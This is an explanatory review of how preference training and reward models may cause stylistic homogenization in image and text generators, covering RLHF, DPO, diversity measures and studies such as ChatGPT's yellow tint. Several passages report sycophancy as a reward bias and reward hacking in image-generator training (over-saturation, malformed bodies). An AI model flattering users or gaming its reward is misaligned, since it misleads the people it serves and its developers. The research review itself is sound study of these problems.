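# Stylistic homogenization in generative models as evidence of preference-training side effects

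## Preference training, reward models and the inference from style to bias

Stylistic homogenization is the drift of image and text generators towards looks and phrases that users did not ask for. A well-known example is the yellow tint of the pictures that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, produced in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced the image generator on 25 March, and Know Your Meme's *AI Art Becoming Yellow* dates the first complaints on Reddit to the same week. The tint appeared even in pictures meant to be exact copies of a source image, according to Freepik's *Fixing OpenAI’s color bias with simple RGB scaling*. Its cause is uncertain. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a technical evaluation of the generator, suggests an imbalance of colours in the training data. OpenAI's announcement credits "aggressive post-training" with part of the generator's fluency, but gives no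 details.

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after its first, largest round of training. Much of it is usually preference training, which pushes a model towards outputs that people or other models judged better in comparisons. If people shown two pictures lean slightly towards the warmer one, preference training might turn that lean into a warm tint across the model's pictures. The tint would be visible evidence of a flaw in the scoring, and the same scoring might contain other flaws that are much harder to see, such as a preference for flattery or for certain faces. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern's website, takes a similar view. It treats the loss of variety as a side effect of preference learning and describes the other side effects as "subtle and hard to trace". In at least one case, a developer did trace a side effect to its source. OpenAI's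 *Where the goblins came from* (2026) linked the overuse of goblins in its models' metaphors to a reward that scored them too highly.

Whether the step from a visible habit to an invisible flaw is sound depends on how the training works.

### The stages of training

A language model starts out as a base model, which has only been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had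 gone through post-training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. It is still trained to predict the next token, but on a small, selected set of questions with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using methods it later applied to ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the example answers, and the set covered about 13,000 prompts. Developers now often take the examples from other models, which passes on the style of those models' answers along with the content. The SFT set for Tülu 3, for instance, has about a million examples, most of them synthetic, from models such as GPT-4o.

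The next step is to collect comparisons. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each one yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a difficult task. Comparisons can also be collected more cheaply. Lambert notes that Midjourney, an image generator, offers users several pictures per request, and the company trains on which one they select. Many smaller teams use a language model as the judge. In each case, the winner is only better than the alternatives offered and may still be wrong.

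From these choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer to a prompt a single score. It is usually the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs a number in place of text. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function σ of the difference between their rewards:

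P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that A will win about 73 comparisons in 100. With a difference of 0.2, A would win only about 55. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1, and a score can't be interpreted without another to compare it with.

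Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is about 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point higher and 1.31 if it scores the loser one point higher. The loss does not take into account why a judge made a choice. If longer answers win more often, the score can rise with length, whether judges valued the extra information or were just impressed by the effort. The fit is also not very close. InstructGPT's reward models predicted about 72% of the choices made by the contractors whose rankings they were trained on, and about 70% of those made by other contractors.

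In the last stage the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the SFT model against these scores. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The whole sequence goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the reference model, the fixed copy from which this stage started. The first term is the expected reward, that is, the average score of the answers that the model now gives. The second is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence compares the two models' distributions over answers, and each sampled answer contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one. If training has doubled an answer's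 probability and β is 0.1, say, that answer loses 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07 points of reward. A larger β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a smaller one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is only accurate on the kind of answers it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable when a model strays far from them. The penalty also preserves variety and guards against mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many acceptable answers. But it depends only on how far the probabilities shift, so it penalizes a change of tone as much as a gain in accuracy that shifts them equally far.

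Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint still applies implicitly because the formula contains the reference model. DPO also has an implicit reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. Researchers can therefore study what a DPO model's reward favours, but they have to calculate it from both models' probabilities because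 there is no separate reward model to query.

Few recent models follow the InstructGPT sequence exactly. Tülu 3 adds a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the developers sampled answers from a model partway through reinforcement learning, filtered them, and used about 800,000 as SFT examples before another round of reinforcement learning. The leading companies run many such rounds and publish little about them. Lambert still attributes style mostly to preference training and the basic question-and-answer format to SFT. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but when one stage's outputs become the next stage's training examples, a turn of phrase can first appear in one stage and become more common in another.

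### What counts as a reward bias

A reward bias is a tendency of the reward to score outputs higher for a feature that does not make them better. Nobody has an independent measure of whether an output is better, so researchers usually rely on human judgement, which is also where the reward came from.

Sometimes the bias comes from the raters. They may pick the answer that agrees with them, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will then reward agreement. Lambert puts sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or deferring to their opinions, in this class, and points out that instructions to raters seldom cover it. In other cases the raters have only a slight preference, or none, and the reward model adds the bias by treating a chance pattern in the data as a sign of quality. Sometimes the reward model is right to favour a feature because people want it. A reader who asks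 for the steps of a recipe, for example, probably likes a numbered list.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell these cases apart. It uses counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of outputs that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. The features were length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to increase the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that the model had rewritten both versions. For each feature, three people judged 100 pairs, and four reward models scored pairs of the same kind.

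This gives two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature gets the higher score. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model's ranking differs from the human majority's. A good reward model should have zero miscalibration, but its skew should match the human skew. If people choose the list in four out of five pairs, for example, the model should score the list higher just as often.

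The reward models' preference for lists mostly matched people's. They chose the list in 89.5% of pairs and contradicted the human majority in only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, they contradicted it in more than half. Their training data favored jargon only slightly. When just one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time, so most of the jargon bias seems to have come from the models rather than the data. All four reward models were trained on the same collection of comparisons, so these proportions may be specific to it.

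The origin of sycophancy is harder to identify. The reward models favoured the flattering version about as often as people did, which Bharadwaj and colleagues read as a reflection of human tendencies. But the reward models also disagreed with people on a substantial share of the individual pairs. The two findings are compatible because skew measures only how often flattery was chosen overall. If people chose the flattering version in one half of the pairs and the model chose it in the other half, their skews would be identical but they would disagree on every pair, giving a miscalibration of 100%. The human rate was also only around 50%, which shows no overall preference for flattery. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, so a developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could introduce a bias that the humans did not have.

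Some biases are also easier to notice than others. Lambert counts wordiness and formatting among the easier ones to detect and correct. Even these are far from solved, since *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models fell to near-random accuracy once the test controlled for style. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) list discrimination alongside response length among the false cues that reward models exploit. Discrimination is harder to see than length because it may consist of treating one group slightly worse over thousands of answers, which a single answer would hardly show. Other biases look like virtues. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searched 50 scored pairs for the features that drove one reward model's scores and identified six suspected features, including prestigious language and uncertainty expressed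 in numbers. Most readers would take the latter for a sign of care.

A visible habit is a stylistic feature that the user did not request and that readers or viewers notice across many outputs. A hidden bias is a reward bias whose effect is hard to notice in a single output.

### The five premises

Inferring a hidden bias from a visible habit requires the following premises, illustrated with the yellow tint.

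1. The outputs converge on something unrequested. Pictures made for unrelated requests share a warm cast, and the requests do not account for it.

2. Preference training caused the convergence. The rival explanations are the pretraining data, the SFT examples and, for images, the machinery that turns the model's internal code into pixels.

3. Preference training had this effect because the reward favoured the feature. Warm pictures scored higher for being warm. The premise excludes the possibility that warmth merely accompanied something else that scored well, such as soft lighting, or that training narrowed the outputs around a look that was already common.

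4. The size of the habit measures the strength of that favour. A deeper tint means a larger reward for warmth, and a ranking of a model's habits by size is also a ranking of its reward biases.

5. A reward that errs visibly also errs where nobody sees it. If the scoring went wrong on colour, it probably went wrong on faces or flattery too. The word "errs" already assumes that the people choosing between pictures did not simply want warm ones.

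The fourth premise matters only for measurement, so someone who needs only a warning sign can leave it out. The fifth, a claim about how errors cluster within a reward, does not follow from the other four. Even a complete history of how training produced the tint would not show whether the fifth premise is true.

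## What stylistic homogenization is and how it is measured

Researchers use "homogenization" to mean at least three different things, and the first premise, that outputs converge on something unrequested, could refer to any of them.

Stylistic homogenization takes three forms. The first is repetition, a lack of variety among a model's answers to a single prompt. For example, a chatbot asked fifty times for a metaphor about time might compare it to a river in forty of its answers. The second is a default feature, which appears in answers to unrelated prompts. Examples are the yellow tint in generated images and a chatbot's habit of ending recipes, cover letters and bedtime stories with an offer of further help. The third is similarity between models, where systems from different developers give much the same answer to the same prompt.

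Each can occur without the others. A model can always compare time to a river without mentioning rivers in unrelated writing, such as recipes. *Generative AI mode collapse* notes that some chatbots steer poems towards rhyme when nobody asked for it, but such a chatbot could still write fifty quite different rhyming poems about the sea. Two models that both drew evenly on the same forty metaphors would be very similar, though neither would repeat itself much.

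Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 language models on 279 open-ended prompts, with at least 30 answers from each model to each prompt. On one of their 25 measures, which concerns stock openings, two answers from the same model differed by 0.068 on average, two answers from different models to the same prompt by 0.324, and two answers drawn at random from all models and prompts by 0.357. So each model tends to open its answers in a similar way, while openings from different models differ almost as much as random pairs.

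Some other effects can be mistaken for homogenization. A style that the user requested doesn't count, which is why Qiu and colleagues deleted instructions such as "write in bullet points" from their prompts. A rendering fault doesn't count either. If converting an ordinary photograph into an image model's internal code and back turned it yellow, the reward would not be the cause. Model collapse, the degradation of models that train on generated data round after round, is different from mode collapse. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes model collapse as a progressive loss of the rarer outputs. It can therefore produce repetition, but repetition can also arise in a model that was never trained on generated text.

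### Four measures

The oldest of the common measures, distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. Suppose a model gives three answers: "time is a river", "time is a river" and "time is a thief". They contain 12 words, of which 5 are different, so distinct-1 is 5/12, or about 0.42. Of the 9 word pairs, 4 are different, so distinct-2 is about 0.44. If no word were repeated, both scores would be 1.

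Distinct-1 falls as the text grows. Collecting the same three answers twice lowers it to 5/24, although the mix of answers has not changed. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) found that the measure penalizes longer texts for this kind of reason, and they correct it by comparing the number of different words with the expected number.

Mean embedding distance is meant to capture meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their similarity, and for n answers with vectors z the mean is

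2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

The distance is 1 minus the mean similarity. In the example, the two river answers have a similarity of 1. If each has a similarity of 0.7 to the thief answer, the mean is (1 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8 and the distance is 0.2. Three mild rewordings of one idea, each 0.8 similar to the others, would also have a distance of 0.2, so the average cannot distinguish one dominant answer with a few exceptions from a set of near-paraphrases.

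A worse defect for the study of style is that embeddings track meaning better than form. Qiu and colleagues asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning but at only 0.14 with the ratings of form, a correlation that was not statistically significant. The ratings of form depended a good deal on lists, headings and length, which the embeddings barely captured. High embedding similarity therefore mostly shows that answers share their content.

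The Vendi score expresses variety as an effective number of different outputs. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where a forest with ten equally common species counts as more diverse than one with ten species of which nine are rare. To compute it, one fills an n × n table K with the similarities between all the outputs, divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues λ. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of different species. The score is

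exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If 90 of 100 answers are the same river metaphor and 10 are the same thief metaphor, and the two metaphors have a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 (the rest are 0) and the Vendi score is about 1.38. An even split would score 2, and 100 copies of one answer would score 1. If the similarity between the two metaphors is instead 0.7, a value an embedding model might well assign, the score for the 90/10 split drops to about 1.21. The score misses any difference that the similarity function misses, but a researcher can choose a function that compares headings or colours instead of meanings. DivGenBench is a benchmark that tests the variety of image generators' output.

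Incoherent text can score as diverse on all of these measures. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw et al., 2026) reports that two very small models appeared remarkably diverse in Japanese and Basque, but reading their outputs showed that they were incoherent strings of characters.

A default feature can be measured more simply, by comparing its rate per thousand words with a baseline. Suppose a chatbot writes "goblin" 12 times in 60,000 words, or 0.2 times per thousand, which is 20 times the human rate of 0.01. If 9 of those 12 uses come from 10,000 words of fantasy stories that users asked for, the remaining text has 3 uses in 50,000 words, a rate of 0.06, or 6 times the human rate. And if the chatbot's base model already wrote "goblin" 0.05 times per thousand words on the same requests, later training has barely raised the rate. The habit can therefore look strong, moderate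 or mostly acquired in pretraining, depending on which text is counted and which baseline is used.

### Artificial Hivemind and the choice of baseline

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), is the best-known study of how much models repeat themselves and resemble each other. It won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to The Hechinger Report. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that users had sent to chatbots and selected 100 for the main test. They had more than 70 models answer each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness, and used an OpenAI embedding model to measure how similar the answers were.

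The average similarity among a single model's 50 answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, reached 0.81 and shared whole phrases in a product description for iPhone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, which they describe as a reference for the scale and not as a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that almost any sensible writer would exceed that range, because two answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using answers from 43 of the original models,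 they looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% above 0.8 for same-model pairs, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. This suggests some repetition beyond what a shared request produces, but much less than the comparison with random pairs implies.

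Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the study's most famous example, in which metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. A language model labelled what each metaphor compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of the original answers, and weavers and related images in about 3%. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 models, the river's share was 80% and the effective number of comparisons was 6.2. However, 132 of these answers offered several metaphors, and among the answers that gave just one, the effective number was 1.9.

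Even this does not show that the models are narrower than people, who have also compared time to a river since antiquity. A human baseline is hard to get. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Davey and colleagues got around this by using OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, some of whom had answered the same prompts. For each of 390 prompts in 13 languages, they compared about three human answers with 50 answers from each of 23 models. The table shows their results beside the other figures. All the figures were computed with the same embedding model, but the prompts differ between studies.

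| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas, written by models | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, one model twice | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

The gap between 0.86 and 0.66 somewhat overstates how much more varied people's answers are, because it compares one model with several people. A fairer comparison is between two models and two people, which gives similarity scores of 0.75 and 0.66. The models are still more alike in every language except Basque. Their answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. When Davey and colleagues cut all answers to 500 characters, the same-model gap hardly changed. They did not repeat this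 check for the comparison between different models, so length could account for part of that smaller gap.

Ratings avoid the embedding problem. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models and people rated emotions on a scale from 1 to 6. With American personas, the models used an effective 2.8 of the six points and people used 4.9.

A base model is the natural baseline for measuring the effects of later training, but the result depends heavily on the prompt. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and got varied continuations, from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, compared time to a river in 87% of its continuations. A finished chatbot therefore looks drastically narrowed when compared with its base model under the plain prompt, but much less so under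 the assistant-style prompt, where the two look similar. The test covered only metaphors on five topics, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The wording of the request also matters. "Write a metaphor about time" does not ask for originality, so a familiar image is a reasonable answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling imagery that avoids clichés, the share of classifiable answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, treat diversity as a joint property of the answers, the prompt and the model that scores them. This seems right, and it means that a claim that a model "lacks diversity" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt and the scoring model.

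### Why similarity between models does not identify a cause

Evidence that models are becoming more alike is mixed. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between 2023 and 2026. On a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the mean embedding distance between different developers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from Artificial Hivemind, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Qiu and colleagues also found that embedding distance fell, by 10% between 2024 and 2026. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance between models rose by 10%, and the differences in formulaic closings more than doubled. Models seem to be converging in the gist of their answers while several of their mannerisms diverge.

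Similarity scores can't show whether preference training made models' outputs alike, because there are several other possible causes. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text. Patel and colleagues add common training techniques and distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, used training examples from DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ and several GPT models. Olmo 3 could have picked up a phrase that is common in those examples even if no reward had ever favoured it. Preference training would be the cause if developers hired raters from the same pool, or used the same language model as a judge, and so trained their models towards the same preferences.

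Base models from different developers share some metaphors even before any preference training of their own. With the assistant-style prompt, the base models of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 all most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. This suggests that the shared metaphors come from pretraining, but doesn't prove it. *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that so much of ChatGPT's writing is now on the web that models without preference training end up imitating it. A base model may therefore have picked up the effects of another company's preference training.

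A lack of similarity between models is also not evidence against a reward bias, because a reward that only one company uses, like the one behind OpenAI's goblins, would tend to make that company's models differ from other companies' models.

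## Colour casts, house styles and the reward models behind image generators

If a mannerism appears only in one company's models, that company's reward may have caused it. The yellow tint seems to be one example. TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images?* describes it as very specific to ChatGPT, although some of the early complaints that Know Your Meme collected also concern Midjourney and OpenAI's older generator, DALL-E. Outsiders cannot examine how OpenAI, Midjourney or Google train their models, so experiments on open models, where researchers choose the reward themselves, are a much better guide to causes.

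### Closed systems: yellow, pink and the Midjourney look

On 29 March 2025, four days after the launch, a Reddit user described trying for two days to make a travel poster without the tint. Asking for natural colours didn't help, nor did listing exact colour codes with no yellow. Asking for cooler tones turned everything blue, even the greens. The topic didn't go viral until May.

Freepik, a stock-image company, measured the tint by asking GPT-4o for exact copies of a set of reference pictures and comparing the average red, green and blue values before and after. All three fell slightly, which made the copies darker, and blue fell by far the most, which made them yellower. Adding a fixed amount back to each colour (12 points for blue and 5 for red, for example) over-corrected some pictures and hardly changed others. Multiplying each colour by its own factor worked better, so the tint behaves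 roughly like a coloured filter over the whole picture.

Most of the proposed explanations concern the training data, such as photographs taken at golden hour, old paintings, and faded or sepia prints. Complaints began within days of the launch, too early for the cast to have originated in the new generator's own output. This rules out another popular theory, that the cast came from training on the many yellowish pictures users had made in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. The cast could also come from raters' preference for warm pictures or from a fault in the decoder, which turns the model's internal code into pixels. Freepik's test shows that users' prompts didn't cause the cast, but it can't separate the remaining explanations, because a copy comes from the same trained model and decoder as any other picture. To separate them, an outsider would have to send a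 photograph through the encoder and decoder alone or try the model as it was before preference training, and OpenAI doesn't offer either option.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a cause. Its launch post mentions "multiple limitations" without naming the tint, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the newest model's training data only in general terms. It is also unclear whether the tint survives. OpenAI promises "more natural lighting and richer textures" in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), which may or may not refer to the tint. An unofficial reseller advertises the previous model as much less yellow in *GPT Image 2 is here* (imgs2.pages.dev), but this is marketing. Repeating Freepik's copying test would answer the question with little effort, but nobody seems to have published a repeat.

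A case from Google gives reason to suspect the decoder and the steps around it. *Edited images return with a slight pink color cast*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, reports that two of the company's image models, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2, turned whole pictures slightly pink when asked, for example, to change only the shoes in a photograph. The cast first appeared when Google replaced the preview versions of the models with the current ones. It was visible at 2K and 4K resolution but barely or not at all at 1K, and it was the same through two different access services.

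If the pink cast were a learned preference, it would presumably appear at every image size. A cast that depends on resolution suggests a fault in how large images are processed, as the post's author also suspects. The evidence is thin, consisting of one detailed report and a short reply confirming it, and a new version may well have brought new weights too. Still, the pink models would have failed Freepik's copying test in the same way as the yellow one, so failing that test is not evidence of a learned preference.

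The pink also deepened each time a user fed an edited picture back in. If the yellow tint accumulated in the same way, that might explain why so many people in May 2025 thought AI pictures were "getting more and more yellow", even if the model had not changed. According to *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues, bugs, and work-around tips*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, visible noise in the company's next generator also grew from one picture to the next, until a fix made each picture independent of earlier ones. Some noise remained after the fix, but the growth had come from how the system chained pictures together.

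Midjourney's house style poses a different problem, because it may be deliberate. Users recognize a polished, generic "Midjourney look" and recommend the service's personalization setting to avoid it. Because Midjourney trains on its users' selections, a preference for more striking pictures would directly shape the model. But some users believe the company aimed for a popular look from the start, to get away from the flatness of early generators, which would make the style a product decision rather than a side effect.

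Similar looks can also spread between companies without any preference training. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) argues that developers rely on the same few automatic tools to rate the beauty of images. It quotes a complaint that one of these tools, LAION-Aesthetics, is highly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds and overly soft textures. Many developers use LAION-Aesthetics to pick out high-quality training images. A generator trained only on images selected this way could produce soft, glossy pictures before preference training began. This makes the second premise, that preference training caused the convergence, harder to establish for images.

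### One generator, several rewards

Most current image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains. For preference training, researchers mostly use a handful of public reward models, several of which are built on CLIP or BLIP, two older models that learned to match pictures with captions. The table is based on descriptions in *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026).

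| Reward model | Built from | Training data | Instruction to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | Users' choices among more than 500,000 generated images | Click the image you personally prefer |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 choices | Rank by aesthetic appeal, match with the prompt and image quality |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.5 million pairs, some with real photographs | Much the same as for HPSv2 |
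| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 comparisons | Rank by match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |

Shen and colleagues studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. They used two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, to produce 16 candidate fillings for each incomplete picture. A reward model scored the candidates, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair for DPO. They repeated this with nine reward models and kept everything else the same, including the number of training steps and the strength of the penalty. They also trained on randomly chosen pairs as a control.

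Training on HPSv2's choices produced bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while training on PickScore's produced dim, simple pictures with muted colours. The researchers judged this by eye from sample pictures and did not measure brightness, but some of their scores fit this observation. On one benchmark, BrushNet's average HPSv2 score was 27.51 before training and 27.50 after training on random pairs. It fell to 27.32 after training on PickScore's choices, so pictures closer to PickScore's preferences scored slightly lower on HPSv2.

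This is far better causal evidence than anything available for the yellow tint. Both versions of BrushNet had the same pretraining data, decoder and training procedure, so none of these can explain why one came out bright and the other dim. Extra training alone changes little, as the random pairs show. The two looks are opposites, so preference training doesn't always make pictures brighter. A general liking for bright pictures isn't enough to explain the difference either, because both reward models learned from people's choices. Each look reflects a particular reward model, with its own raters, instructions and images.

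The experiment gives weaker support to the third premise, that the reward favoured the feature itself. HPSv2 may reward fine detail, for example, and brightness may have increased because the detailed candidates also tended to be bright. Scoring one picture at several brightness levels would help to settle this.

The same reward bias can also harm one generator's pictures and improve another's. HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant pictures so vibrant that they looked unnatural, but it improved FLUX.1 Fill's plain ones. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the results, BrushNet's score rose from 79.4 to 79.9 with HPSv2 and to 82.7 with PickScore, while FLUX.1 Fill's rose from 83.9 to 84.7 with HPSv2 and to 84.2 with PickScore. Somebody who looked only at FLUX.1 Fill might therefore never notice HPSv2's bias. Pairs chosen by the average ranking of all the reward models gave more balanced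 pictures with both generators.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar contrast using another generator, Janus-Pro, and reinforcement learning instead of DPO. With HPS as the reward, the pictures became over-saturated. When the reward came from an object detector, or from a model that checks whether a picture matches its prompt, the scenes became simple and centred on the requested objects. Adding the detector to HPS did not fix the over-saturation. The effect is unlikely to depend on one laboratory's set-up, because HPS led to vivid colour in both studies despite their different generators and algorithms.

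Hong and colleagues also found malformed bodies and objects under every reward they tried, including duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. The reward models were poor at detecting these defects. In 202 pairs where only one picture was defective, HPS scored the intact picture higher in 108, little better than chance, and LAION-Aesthetics did so in only 84. Comparing rewards is a good way to trace a trait that only one of them produces, but a flaw that they all share will look like a property of the generator or of the training in general.

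### Preference mode collapse

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines preference mode collapse as a generator converging on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, such as ones with a single style or constant overexposure, and losing much of its variety even as its reward rises. A generator that can no longer produce a dark picture on request is closer to this definition than one whose average brightness has merely changed.

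To measure this they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts with 800 for each of four dimensions: the identity of the people shown, artistic style, layout and photographic tone. Each prompt specifies a variation, such as a particular style or a "low key" (mostly dark) photograph. The benchmark therefore tests how much of the requested variety a generator delivers, rather than how much its images vary for one vague prompt. A generator that makes every picture bright by default but darkens it when asked could still do well.

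Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Dev, an open generator, against HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2. They compared three existing training methods (DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO) with their own, D2-Align. A lower number means more variety for faces, while a higher number means more variety for the other three dimensions.

| Generator | HPSv2.1 score | Faces (lower is better) | Styles | Layout | Tone |
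|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev, before this training | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D2-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety. Its coverage of styles fell by about three quarters. In the sample pictures, it and DanceGRPO produced nearly identical faces for prompts that asked for different people, and did not follow requests for black and white. SRPO became more varied on three of the four dimensions, but its HPSv2.1 score fell. Preference training against a biased reward therefore does not have to reduce a generator's variety. The effect depends on the method and how strongly it optimizes the reward. Adding CLIP as a second reward alongside HPSv2.1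 also helped, raising Flow-GRPO's style score from 0.044 to 0.133.

Chen and colleagues object that the usual remedy, a KL penalty, limits how far the generator moves but does not change its direction. D2-Align tries to change the direction by using the way HPSv2.1 scores pictures. HPSv2.1 converts the picture and the prompt into vectors and takes the cosine similarity between them as the score. The researchers noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy picture lowered its score and brought it closer to human judgement. This suggested that shifting the prompt's vector could offset some of the bias, so they set out to learn the best shift instead of guessing at words.

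In the first stage the generator stays frozen while training finds a vector b. Adding b to the prompt's vector and subtracting it from the prompt's vector gives two new vectors, e₊ and e₋ (both rescaled to length 1), and the corrected prompt vector is

ẽ = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋).

With ω at 1.5, the value that worked best, this goes past e₊ by half the distance between the two. Training first chooses b to maximise the score of the frozen generator's pictures against ẽ. In the second stage, b stays fixed and the generator trains against the corrected score. The correction can be understood as moving the target closer to what the generator already produces, so that added gloss raises the score less than before.

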